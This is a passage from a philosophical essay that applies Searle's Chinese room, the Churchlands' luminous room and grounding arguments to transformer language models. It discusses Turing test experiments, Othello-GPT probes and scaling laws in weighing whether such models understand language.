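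The Churchlands' remark about aeroplanes and eggs applies here too. Everything known to be conscious is alive and has neurons, but it also has DNA and a body full of water, and a list of shared features cannot show which ones consciousness requires. Seth's proposal at least gives a reason for choosing metabolism. It explains why hunger and pain matter to an animal, though it is less clear why understanding a sentence about elephants should depend on keeping a body alive.

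Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons is the best-known challenge to both. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so that her behaviour never changes. If chips cannot support consciousness, her experience must either vanish suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, or fade slowly while she still sincerely says that her headache is as bad as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same.

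Seth doubts that such chips are possible. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so an exact replacement might need a metabolism as well. This is a good reason not to assume that neurons only pass on signals. But a chip could perhaps use a sensor or a calculation to fire at the same moments without producing waste. The work of Spieler and colleagues makes this more plausible, though the neuron they copied was a simulation with no metabolism.

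So far, surgeons have replaced only parts at the edge of the nervous system. A cochlear implant takes over from damaged cells in the ear by turning sound into electrical pulses and delivering them to the auditory nerve. Many users can follow a conversation, and they can also describe what they hear, which Mead's chips could not. But their auditory nerve and cortex still consist of living neurons, and nobody has replaced enough of the cortex with electronics to ask the patient whether anything is missing.

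## The Chinese room applied to transformer language models

When Searle described the Chinese room, no program could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, so he had to ask his readers to imagine one. Language models now hold fluent conversations in Chinese. They are also ordinary programs, so a man with a pencil could in principle carry out all their steps, though he would need a very different rule book from the one Searle described.

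### A rule book made of numbers

Suppose people outside the room again ask the man for his favourite colour. His new rule book begins with a table that has an entry for every token, which in Chinese is usually a character or a short string of characters. He finds each token of the question in the table and copies the list of several thousand numbers beside it. He then does only arithmetic on these lists, multiplying the numbers by the model's weights, adding up the results and applying a few simple functions. He repeats this for each of the model's dozens of layers, then calculates a probability for every token in the table and rolls dice to choose one. He writes that token down as the start of his answer and repeats the procedure to get the next token.

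The instructions would fit on a few pages, because the same steps repeat with different weights. The weights of a model with 70 billion of them would fill 70,000 volumes, with 1,000 numbers on a page and 1,000 pages in a volume.

For each token, the man uses nearly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 140 billion operations. If he does one operation a second and never stops, a single token takes him about 4,400 years. The table also shows how long the work would take if 8 billion people could share it perfectly.

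| Task | Operations | One man | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4,400 years | 18 seconds |
| Reading a 20-token question and writing a 50-token answer | 9.7 × 10¹² | 306,000 years | 20 minutes |
| Training on 10 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ years | 17 million years |

The second row is based on 69 passes through the model, because the last of the 20 passes for the question also produces the first token of the answer. The third is based on about six operations per weight for each token, since backpropagation adds roughly twice the work of the forward pass. All three rows exclude the work of comparing tokens with each other, which is relatively small for short texts.

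Answering one question would take the man about as long as our species has existed. To memorise the rule book, as in Searle's answer to the systems reply, he would need 2,200 years to read the weights at one a second. Searle can say that none of this matters in principle.

The new rule book differs from Searle's in how it is made as well as in size. Programmers wrote Searle's, and someone who read Chinese could presumably have found the rule for questions about colours. A language model's weights come from training, and a team that knew no Chinese could produce them using Chinese text. In 1980 Searle said that any meaning a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. A language model's programmers may have no such meaning in mind, so the remaining possible sources are its users and the millions of people who wrote the training text.

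A transformer also uses the same weights to answer questions on almost any subject, whereas Schank's program needed a restaurant script to answer questions about restaurants. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, credit this generality to attention, which makes it practical to train on massive amounts of text.

These changes do not help the man learn Chinese. He sees even less of it than before, since he handles characters only at the beginning and the end. But his ignorance is also weaker evidence about the whole room because, as with any distributed network, nobody would expect him to find meanings in the individual numbers. The new rule book therefore weakens the intuition for readers who relied on the man's point of view, but not for those who already accept axiom 3.

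### Applying the arguments of 1990

Searle's axioms apply unchanged to a transformer, since its weights and arithmetic are formal. If the argument works, it shows that running a certain program is not enough to give a transformer a mind, but it leaves open whether language models understand anything.

A transformer seems to qualify for the Churchlands' exemption of neural networks from the Chinese room argument, because it spends nearly all its time transforming vectors. But text enters and leaves it as separate tokens, and the chip that runs it follows a stored program. People also speak and write in separate words, so the tokens are not a serious problem for the Churchlands. The stored program is harder to reconcile with their view, although they cited networks simulated on ordinary computers as evidence for it.

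The Churchlands were too quick to exempt neural networks from the Chinese room argument, as Chalmers pointed out, because the numbers in a network are formal items too. They could still say that we can't infer anything about the model from the man's ignorance of Chinese. They would not have to say that the model thinks, since they also wanted a thinking machine to be organised like a brain, and a transformer lacks the brain's feedback connections.

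In Chalmers's sense of the word, a transformer's tokens are the numbers it calculates with, not the pieces of text. Each piece of text has an identification number, perhaps 4,100 for "elephant" and 9,200 for "apple". These identification numbers are as arbitrary as the atoms of a LISP program, and swapping them, along with the corresponding rows of the table, would not change how the model works. But once the man has looked up "elephant" in the table, the word is represented by a pattern of thousands of numbers that resembles the patterns for other animals. If the model's concepts are patterns of this kind, the model is subsymbolic by Chalmers's criterion, and his revised axiom does not rule out meaning in it. Interpretability research suggests that whether the concepts are such patterns varies from one skill to another.

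### The case that language models are Chinese rooms

Ling (2023) was one of the first people to apply Searle's label to a modern chatbot, and did so because the chatbot made mistakes. For *ChatGPT (Feb 13 Version) is a Chinese Room*, Ling put 12 questions to an early version of ChatGPT. In one, 2 eggs buy an orange, 2 oranges buy a grapefruit, 2 grapefruits buy a honeydew melon and 2 honeydews buy a watermelon. ChatGPT said a watermelon is worth 2 eggs, but the right answer is 16. Ling concluded that ChatGPT recognised the concept of multiplication without understanding it.

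This reverses Searle's idea. His room answers as well as a native speaker, yet he says it understands nothing. If mistakes made ChatGPT a Chinese room, later models that solve such puzzles easily would not be Chinese rooms.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a better comparison, in which two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, though it has never seen a coconut or a tree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Bender and Koller were applying the reasoning of Searle and Harnad to language models. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however large it becomes.

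The octopus is more like a language model than Searle's man is, because it works out the patterns for itself. The octopus story also avoids using Chinese, a language with 1.3 billion native speakers, to represent the unintelligible. *Agentic Large Language Models* criticises this feature of Searle's story as a Western bias.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, replied that it would fail only because it had listened to just two people. After 20 years connected to a transatlantic internet cable, it might have sensible advice on using sticks to fight off a bear, even though it could not recognise a bear. Language models have since shown that they were right about this. But Bender and Koller's main argument rests on the premise that meaning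 connects words with something outside them, in their view what a speaker intends to communicate, and that no amount of text contains this connection. That argument does not depend on the octopus making mistakes.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) relies on a similar premise, that a transformer trained only on text works in a closed domain where tokens are defined only by their relations to other tokens. It concludes that transformers have what Searle called syntax without semantics, and that choosing outputs at random is not real deliberation. The point about randomness is fair, since the man in Searle's room would not decide anything by rolling dice. But the domain is less closed than the premise suggests, because the people who wrote the training text were usually writing about things outside it.

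*Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) argues that an inherent ambiguity prevents language models from connecting their words with definite concepts. McCarthy's examples of codes count against this to some extent, because a long text has very few sensible interpretations, but a codebreaker already knows English, while a model has only the text. Research by Jiaang Li, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Anders Søgaard, described in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, provides a better reply. They compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images, and found that a simple mathematical mapping could convert the vectors of one kind into those of the other. This would be hard to explain if the text fitted any set of concepts equally well.

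*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* relies on a different premise. It argues that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. It rejects the suggestion that a model could get its meanings from human speakers by using words as they do, but it allows that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model writes. Anyone who thinks language models might have minds will also think they might have intentions, so the claim that they cannot plausibly have the right ones is nearly as controversial as Searle's conclusion.

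Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that a conscious language model could still lack meanings of its own. Searle's story supports the general point, since the man in the room is fully conscious and has no idea what the characters mean. If Krzanowski is right, finding that a model is conscious would not be enough to show that it understands.

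### The case that language models defeat the argument

The journalist Robert Wright thinks language models have the semantics that Searle said computers lack. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he asks readers to imagine a graph that plots animals by deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is about 3 units from the scorpion and 7 from the tiger. A language model builds a similar map during training, but with thousands of dimensions, and puts "shoe" closer to "boot" than to "tree". Searle's rule book has no such map and converts one string of symbols into another without representing what any of them means.

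Wright's key premise is that a word's position on the map represents its meaning. His example makes this premise seem easier to accept than it is, because he has labelled the axes. The man in the room sees only the pairs of numbers. The same three points could represent the prices and weights of three parcels, so Searle would say that the map is more syntax.

Wright expects this objection and points to models that also process images. If someone points a phone at an apple, such a model can identify it and suggest desserts to make with it. He also proposes that understanding should mean processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand something, whether or not the system is conscious. This definition makes the question easier to investigate, but Searle would not accept it, at least in his later work. As Wright notes, Searle's original paper does not list consciousness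 as a requirement, but in 2010 Searle said the argument was about consciousness as well as meaning.

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Vladimír Havlík raises several objections to Searle's argument. Searle once wrote that a computer would need an enormous amount of calculation to recognise a face, whereas people need only a glance. Havlík replies that neural networks now recognise faces on ordinary computers, and takes this as evidence that such abilities, including understanding, do not depend on biology. His argument relies on the premise that a program which does something as well as a brain has the ability and does not merely imitate it. But Searle designed the Chinese room to challenge this premise by imagining a program that performs perfectly, so he can accept every success of language models and still deny that they understand.

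Havlík also argues that syntax always involves a little meaning. Nobody can apply a rule to the dots and dashes of Morse code without first telling them apart, and Havlík calls this distinguishability a "minimal semantic content". He quotes a later remark by Searle that marks count as syntactic only in relation to some meaning they have. However, telling a dot from a dash is what Searle means by responding to a symbol's shape, and the man in the room can do this with Chinese symbols without getting any closer to understanding Chinese.

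Havlík claims that words get their meanings from their relations to all the other expressions in a body of text. He borrows a joke from the philosopher William Rapaport, that grounding the word "cat" in the world would be like supplying a real cat with every dictionary. On this view, pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" helps people coordinate their language with the world, but it does not give the word its meaning. A model trained on enough text would then have everything it needs to learn what words mean. The view does not explain well why "cat" is a word for cats, rather than just a word that often appears near "purr" and "whiskers".

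Sahlgren and Carlsson think the whole dispute goes wrong by treating understanding as a single thing. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box calls out "door!" One listener might use the word correctly in a sentence, another might point at a door, and a third might realise that the person wants help and open it. They say that language models have the first kind of understanding, knowledge of how language is structured, and see no reason to deny that it is real.

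Saying that models understand to some degree is a sensible way to describe what they can do, but it will not satisfy Searle. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees, citing his own partial knowledge of German, but he said a computer's understanding was zero.

In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) object that Searle draws a conclusion about the whole room without specifying where its rules come from. They imagine a rule book that contains an exact simulation of a person who speaks Chinese and English. They argue that if the simulation is causally equivalent to the person, it could understand Chinese even though the man who runs it does not. Searle would deny the equivalence, as he did when critics proposed simulating a brain. The example also does not transfer easily to language models, whose weights come from text and not from copying a speaker. Nunes and Antunes hold that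 an agent grounds a symbol by experiencing, not just reading about, situations where using it is relevant to the agent's goals.

Asking a language model whether it understands language cannot settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT said in 2024 that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning. People write both kinds of answer, and the man in Searle's room could have produced either without knowing that the question was about understanding.

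### What the vectors could refer to

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call a more specific version of the question the *vector grounding problem*, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem. The problem is whether a language model's vectors can be about anything outside language, such as dogs or uranium, or whether people supply all the meaning when they read the output. They conclude that the vectors can refer to such things, even if the model has learned only from text. They first posted their argument in 2023, and the peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in February 2026.

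Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them connect one representation with another, such as a word with a picture of what it describes, with other words, with another speaker's use of the same word, or with facts in a database. Only *referential grounding* connects a representation with the thing it represents, such as the name "Paris" with the city. They think this is the kind that matters here, because the others don't explain how the second representation gets its meaning.

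Sharing a structure with something is not enough to refer to it. Language models arrange colour words much as people arrange colours, with "red" nearer to "orange" than to "green". When researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour names with their numerical codes, it could often work out the codes for other colours. But mappings between two sets of things are too easy to find for one to establish reference, as the animals and parcels show. So Wright's map of meanings would need something more than a matching structure to be a map of animals.

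Mollo and Millière take two further conditions from philosophical theories of how mental states represent things.

The first condition is that a state must carry information about something in the world because of a causal connection with it, as smoke carries information about fire. A language model's connection is indirect, because it passes through the people who wrote the training text. Mollo and Millière argue that the connection is also indirect for many human thoughts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others.

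The second condition is that a state must have the function of carrying its information, as a result of evolution, learning or some other process of selection. This explains how a representation can be wrong. Certain cells in the visual cortex evolved to respond to edges because this helped animals to see, so a cell's response is in error if it fires when there is no edge. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke does not have the function of indicating fire.

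Predicting the next token does not obviously give a model's states this kind of function. If a false statement is common in the training text, a model that predicts it succeeds at its training task. Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the training favours truthful ones. They argue that some internal states survive this process because those states carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers. If such a state leads to a false answer, it has failed at its function. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text could be enough in closed domains such as board games, where the model must track the position to predict the next move.

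The argument from feedback has a weakness, because people reward what they believe to be true. If they all wrongly believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, training will favour a state that makes the model repeat this, and that state's function may be to match people's opinions, not the facts. Mollo and Millière can point out that animals also regularly misrepresent things, as when a nervous animal flees from predators that are not there, but that does not show which function the model's state has. Their argument works better when the reward depends on facts about the world, as when training rewards a model for writing a computer program only if the program works.

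Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. In a comment on Mollo and Millière's summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the reader Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a simple automatic controller, such as a car's cruise control. Engineers also adjust a controller's internal states until those states guide its behaviour successfully. Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents the car's speed, because they say that a system's states can have content even if the system has no mind and understands nothing.

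Mollo and Millière's account is more compatible with Searle's than it first appears. Imagine two models with identical weights, one produced by training and the other by chance, from a random number generator. The man in the room would do the same arithmetic with either. Under Mollo and Millière's conditions, only the trained model's vectors would refer to uranium, because only they have the right history. Reference would then depend on something besides the program, as axiom 3 implies. Their account conflicts with the claim that language models' words are meaningless, but it does not show that running the right program is enough to give them meaning.

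### Cameras and robots

Mollo and Millière disagree with the common expectation that images will solve the problem by connecting words with what they describe. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures with captions. It connects the vector for "dog" with vectors for pictures of dogs, but they see nothing in this training that would give those vectors the function of representing dogs accurately.

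They make the same point with an imaginary brain implant called a *sensorigraph*, which records everything its owner sees, hears and does. A model trained to predict the recordings of millions of people would learn far more about the world than one trained on text, but it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world.

Giving a language model a robot body does not automatically help ground its vectors either. In SayCan, a language model turned a request such as "bring me an apple" into simple steps, and a robot carried them out. The language model did not learn from the robot's successes or failures, so Mollo and Millière think the robot made no difference to what the model's vectors referred to. In their more recent summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they are more positive about robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because training shapes some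 of those models' internal states according to whether the robot's actions succeed.

Searle would recognise all this as the *robot reply*, the suggestion that a computer could understand Chinese if it had a body with cameras, microphones and limbs. He answers, as before, that cameras would only give the man more symbols. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the man receives a paper tape of digits without knowing that they come from a video camera. His rule book includes instructions for using them along with the Chinese characters.

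The answer also applies to a language model that processes images. Such a model might divide a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel. The man would receive 768 numbers for each square and begin multiplying them by the model's weights. He could identify an apple for the people outside without seeing one.

However, the numbers do contain the picture. If the man guessed what they were, he could colour in squares on graph paper, see the apple and notice which characters usually came with it. After enough pictures he would start to learn Chinese. The philosopher Tim Crane similarly thinks that if Searle memorised the rules and then lived and acted among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. Searle could reply that the man would be using his own intelligence and not just following the program. But the man fails to see the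 apple because it reaches him as numbers, which suit the model's weights but not his eyes, so his failure is poor evidence about the model.

Jerry Fodor made a related objection in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs, but argued that Searle had shown only that a man inside a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between the robot's symbols and the world. Fodor thought another kind might work, although he admitted that nobody knew what it was. Mollo and Millière's conditions are one proposal for what that connection could be.

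Searle would find human feedback even less convincing than cameras as a source of understanding. Feedback changes the weights before the man in the room receives them, and he could not tell from the numbers whether anyone had rewarded the model for telling the truth. Mollo and Millière would reply that the relevant facts are in the model's history rather than in the numbers. Searle continued to think of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness, while many other philosophers came to believe that it depends on connections with the world. Harnad, who had always insisted on such connections, argued in 2012 that even a robot with grounded symbols could lack the feeling of understanding.

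## The luminous room applied to language models

Maxwell finally answered his critic by calling for more research, and the Churchlands recommended the same answer to anyone who thinks the right processing could amount to thought. If the critic had lived to see an electromagnetic oscillator glow orange, he would have had to drop his objection. Language models now hold conversations that were far beyond any network in 1990, so perhaps Searle's supporters should drop their objection too.

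### The programme and its authors

Churchland and Churchland offered the luminous room reply on behalf of classical AI, but language models are a success for connectionism, the approach they favoured. A transformer is not quite the machine they described, since it has no recurrent connections. Companies also trained these models to predict text and be useful, not to find out whether a network's processing has the properties of thought.

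Patricia Churchland regards language models as a success for networks. In Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Dr. Patricia Churchland*, an interview that mentions Google's early language model LaMDA, she says that networks learn from examples instead of being programmed, and that language models leave programming strategies "in the dust". She thinks they are more like brains than a programmed computer is, but still very different from brains. At best, she says, they resemble the cortex, and a person with a perfect cortex but none of the older structures around it could not swat a fly. She adds that controlling a body has turned out to be harder than using language. She praises what the models can do but does not say that they understand anything.

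Searle does not seem to have commented publicly on language models before he died. The closest thing is a 2014 book review in which he wrote that superintelligent computers would have, literally, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). This goes further than his 1990 conclusion.

Paul Churchland does not seem to have published anything on language models either. His former student Matthew Brown has applied Churchland's ideas to them, but the conclusions are Brown's.

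### Matching the parts

| Luminous room | Language models | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The theory that light is an electromagnetic wave | The theory that thinking is the right kind of processing | Nobody has said exactly which kind |
| Raising the frequency | Building larger networks and training them on more text | No theory says how large is large enough |
| Visible light | Understanding | People disagree about what it is |
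| The eye, or Hertz's loop of wire | Conversation, or tests of a network's internal activity | People disagree about what a positive result would mean |

The second row looks promising at first. Llama-3.1-405B has about 22 million times as many weights as NETtalk, and both learned by backpropagation. But physicists can calculate how much faster the man would have to move his magnet to make orange light. The nearest thing for language models is a formula for their prediction error, which measures how little probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, when neither training text nor computing power is in short supply, the error depends on the number of weights, N, roughly as follows:

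error ∝ N^(−0.076)

Doubling the number of weights therefore cuts the error by about 5 per cent, and multiplying it by a million cuts the error to about a third, but no formula relates this error to understanding.

The man's slow waves are already the same basic kind of thing as light, only too low in frequency to see. If a network's size works like frequency, NETtalk must have had some faint understanding that nobody noticed, and it is hard to say what it would have understood.

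The mapping fails most seriously in the third row. Physicists in the 1860s disagreed about what light was, but they agreed on how to measure its speed and how it bends and reflects. Fizeau measured its speed without assuming anything about electricity, so his result could have shown that Maxwell was wrong. By contrast, each proposed measure of understanding depends on an assumption that Searle rejects. Relying on conversation assumes that the right behaviour is good evidence of understanding, and relying on a network's internal structure assumes that the right structure is.

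### Conversation as a detector

Neither side in 1990 accepted passing the Turing test as sufficient for a conscious mind, but machines as fluent as today's language models were then only hypothetical.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The five-minute version, first released in 2025, had 126 student participants and 158 paid online participants, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would be judged the person in half its games. Some models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

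| System | Games won in 5 minutes | Games won in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in almost three out of four games. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Ignorance was a fairly reliable sign of a human, because a model has to fake it. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and mostly asked about daily life, opinions and feelings. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human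 Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. It is a flawed test of understanding, because a model can improve its score by using slang.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, think such results come partly from the time limits. They set no limit and tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions closely. Turing described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether an interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in only 16 of 37 games, but they identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37.

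This benchmark is a good idea, but the experiment is weak evidence about current models. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and it was prompted to write formally, in no more than two sentences at a time. Game length also had no significant effect on whether interrogators were right.

A newer model did much better without a time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected it to fail, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on style were wrong more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human.

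In Jones and Bergen's games, models did well only when researchers told them what kind of person to imitate, and Bergen suspected that the models could not work this out for themselves. In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen instead gave ChatGPT the same description of the game that human players received and had it write its own prompt. They added only an instruction about the length of its answers.

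However, they had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with fewer games. Their figures are compatible with judges being right about two thirds of the time in the long run.

Another fault of conversation as a detector is that the result depends on the questioner, whereas the sparks in Hertz's loop of wire did not. In 2022 Douglas Hofstadter reported asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. It gave a date in 2016, and he took answers like this as a sign that it understood nothing. Terrence Sejnowski, Patricia Churchland's long-standing collaborator, then asked the same question after a short introduction saying that nonsensical questions should be answered "Nonsense", and he got that answer. In slides published by the National Academies,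 he proposes a "mirror hypothesis", that a model gives sophisticated answers to sophisticated questions and nonsense in reply to nonsense.

### Looking for a model of the world

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking inside a network for a model of whatever its text describes. The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, from 2022. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from about 20 million games, with no information about the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

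Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The probes were wrong for about 2 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered its activity so that the probes' output showed one disc in the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board.

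So the network had built a record of the board from text alone and used it to choose moves, rather than relying only on which moves tend to follow each other. Many people took this as evidence that language models could similarly build a model of the world that people write about.

Sceptics reply that a network may represent only as much of the world as it needs to predict the next token. Later studies of Othello-GPT suggested that it works out the board from many narrow rules, each covering a few squares in a few situations, similar to the heuristics that other models use for arithmetic. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models gave valid routes nearly every time, but the map implied by those routes contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. When the researchers forced a detour at about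 one turn in a hundred, models trained on efficient routes reached the destination only about two thirds of the time, though a driver who knew the city could easily have found another way.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues did something similar with planets, a choice that suits a comparison with Maxwell. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

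force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

If the network had discovered this law, the extra training should have been easy. Instead, its answers fitted a formula that made no physical sense and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers also tried to recover whole boards from networks trained on Othello. Some of these boards had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones, as one would expect if the networks kept only what they needed.

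These experiments show that accurate prediction does not guarantee an accurate model of the world, but they do not rule out such models in networks, since Li and colleagues could change Othello-GPT's play by changing its record of the board. Training also matters. Vafa's models handled detours far better when trained on random journeys, which covered many more combinations of streets.

Brown thinks people who deny that language models have world models are looking for the wrong thing. In the Blog of the APA, he explains Paul Churchland's view that a trained network's patterns of activity form a map of similarities and differences. For instance, a network that sorts faces into male and female arranges them in a space with typical male faces in one region, typical female faces in another, and ambiguous faces near the border. Concepts are regions of such a space, and reasoning is transforming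 one pattern into another. On this view, a language model's space of patterns is its model of the world.

This view makes it too easy to have a world model, because the taxi network also had a map in this sense, and the map was wrong. But the view directs attention to how accurate a network's map is, which researchers can test. Brown also gives a reason to expect errors. A language model learns about the world indirectly, through language, which Paul Churchland often criticised as a poor medium for representing things.

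Searle could accept all these results, including the favourable ones. A classical chess program that stores the expression KING E1 has a perfect record of the king's position and uses it to choose moves, but Searle would still say that the program does not understand chess. Othello-GPT is more impressive because nobody designed its record of the board. That result counts against the idea that a network trained on text can learn only which words go together, but Searle's argument does not depend on that idea.

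### Whether scale raised the frequency

Larger networks may have done for thought what a higher frequency does for light. The basic operations are still weighted sums and small corrections to the weights, yet language models now write large programs, prove new theorems and pass for native speakers of Finnish. Robert Wright argues in Nonzero that they already have key elements of understanding and will gain more as they develop. In Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada uses cognitive scientists' methods for studying people to argue that language models think more like us than we suppose.

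The Churchlands have a particular reason to take this success seriously. They based their doubts about classical AI on its poor performance, and if failure at a task is evidence that a machine does not think, success must be at least some evidence that it does. This follows from a rule of probability:

P(thinks) = P(thinks if it succeeds) × P(success) + P(thinks if it fails) × P(failure)

Suppose someone gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of being able to think and an even chance of succeeding at a hard task. If failure would lower her estimate to 4 per cent, success has to raise it to 16 per cent, because the two estimates must average 10 per cent. The argument does not establish how large the effect should be. It also does not apply to Searle, who never counted poor performance against a machine.

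In *We Are All Living in Searle's Chinese Room*, Mishra (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same success. Mishra once found Hofstadter's optimism about AI compelling, but now thinks Searle may have been right, because language models are "Chinese Rooms made manifest" that process tokens without comprehension. Searle deserves credit for distinguishing fluent conversation from understanding before any machine could converse fluently without clearly understanding what it said.

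But the success of language models does not confirm that they lack understanding. Searle and his opponents both allowed that a program might converse perfectly, though his opponents expected such a program to understand as well. Since both sides thought this success possible, it does little to decide between them. Mishra's description of the models as sophisticated pattern-matchers does not settle the question either, because the Churchlands think brains also work by transforming patterns.

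The lack of an agreed measure is not evidence for Searle. If nobody in 1864 had been able to measure the speed of light, Maxwell's theory would have been harder to support but just as true. The lack of a measure does, however, make the first reading premature. In the luminous room, a high enough frequency would have produced something the critic himself called light, whereas Searle could talk to the best language model and still deny that it understood anything.

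### Two things called understanding

Part of the disagreement may be over what "understanding" means. Wright's definition leaves out subjective experience, and he thinks we may never know whether language models have any. Searle came to connect his argument with consciousness, so better performance or a more accurate internal map would not have convinced him that a model understands.

The word "light" was once ambiguous in a similar way. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel held thermometers in the colours cast by a prism and found that the temperature rose even beyond the red, where he could see nothing. People could argue about whether to call this invisible radiation light. Physicists now often speak of infrared light but seldom call radio waves light, though both are electromagnetic waves, like visible light. The choice of word no longer matters much, because physicists can explain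 what these waves have in common and why the eye responds only to some of them.

The theory of meaning that the Churchlands hoped for might similarly treat a coyote's understanding of a mound of dirt, a person's understanding of Chinese and whatever a language model does with a sentence as related processes, and explain how they differ. People could then stop arguing about whether what the model does is "real" understanding.

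This would not entirely end the dispute, because the Churchlands and Searle were also arguing about consciousness, and whether a language model feels anything does not depend on how we define understanding. According to Thought Economics, the philosopher Tom McClelland argues that we do not know whether AI could be conscious and do not yet know how to find out.
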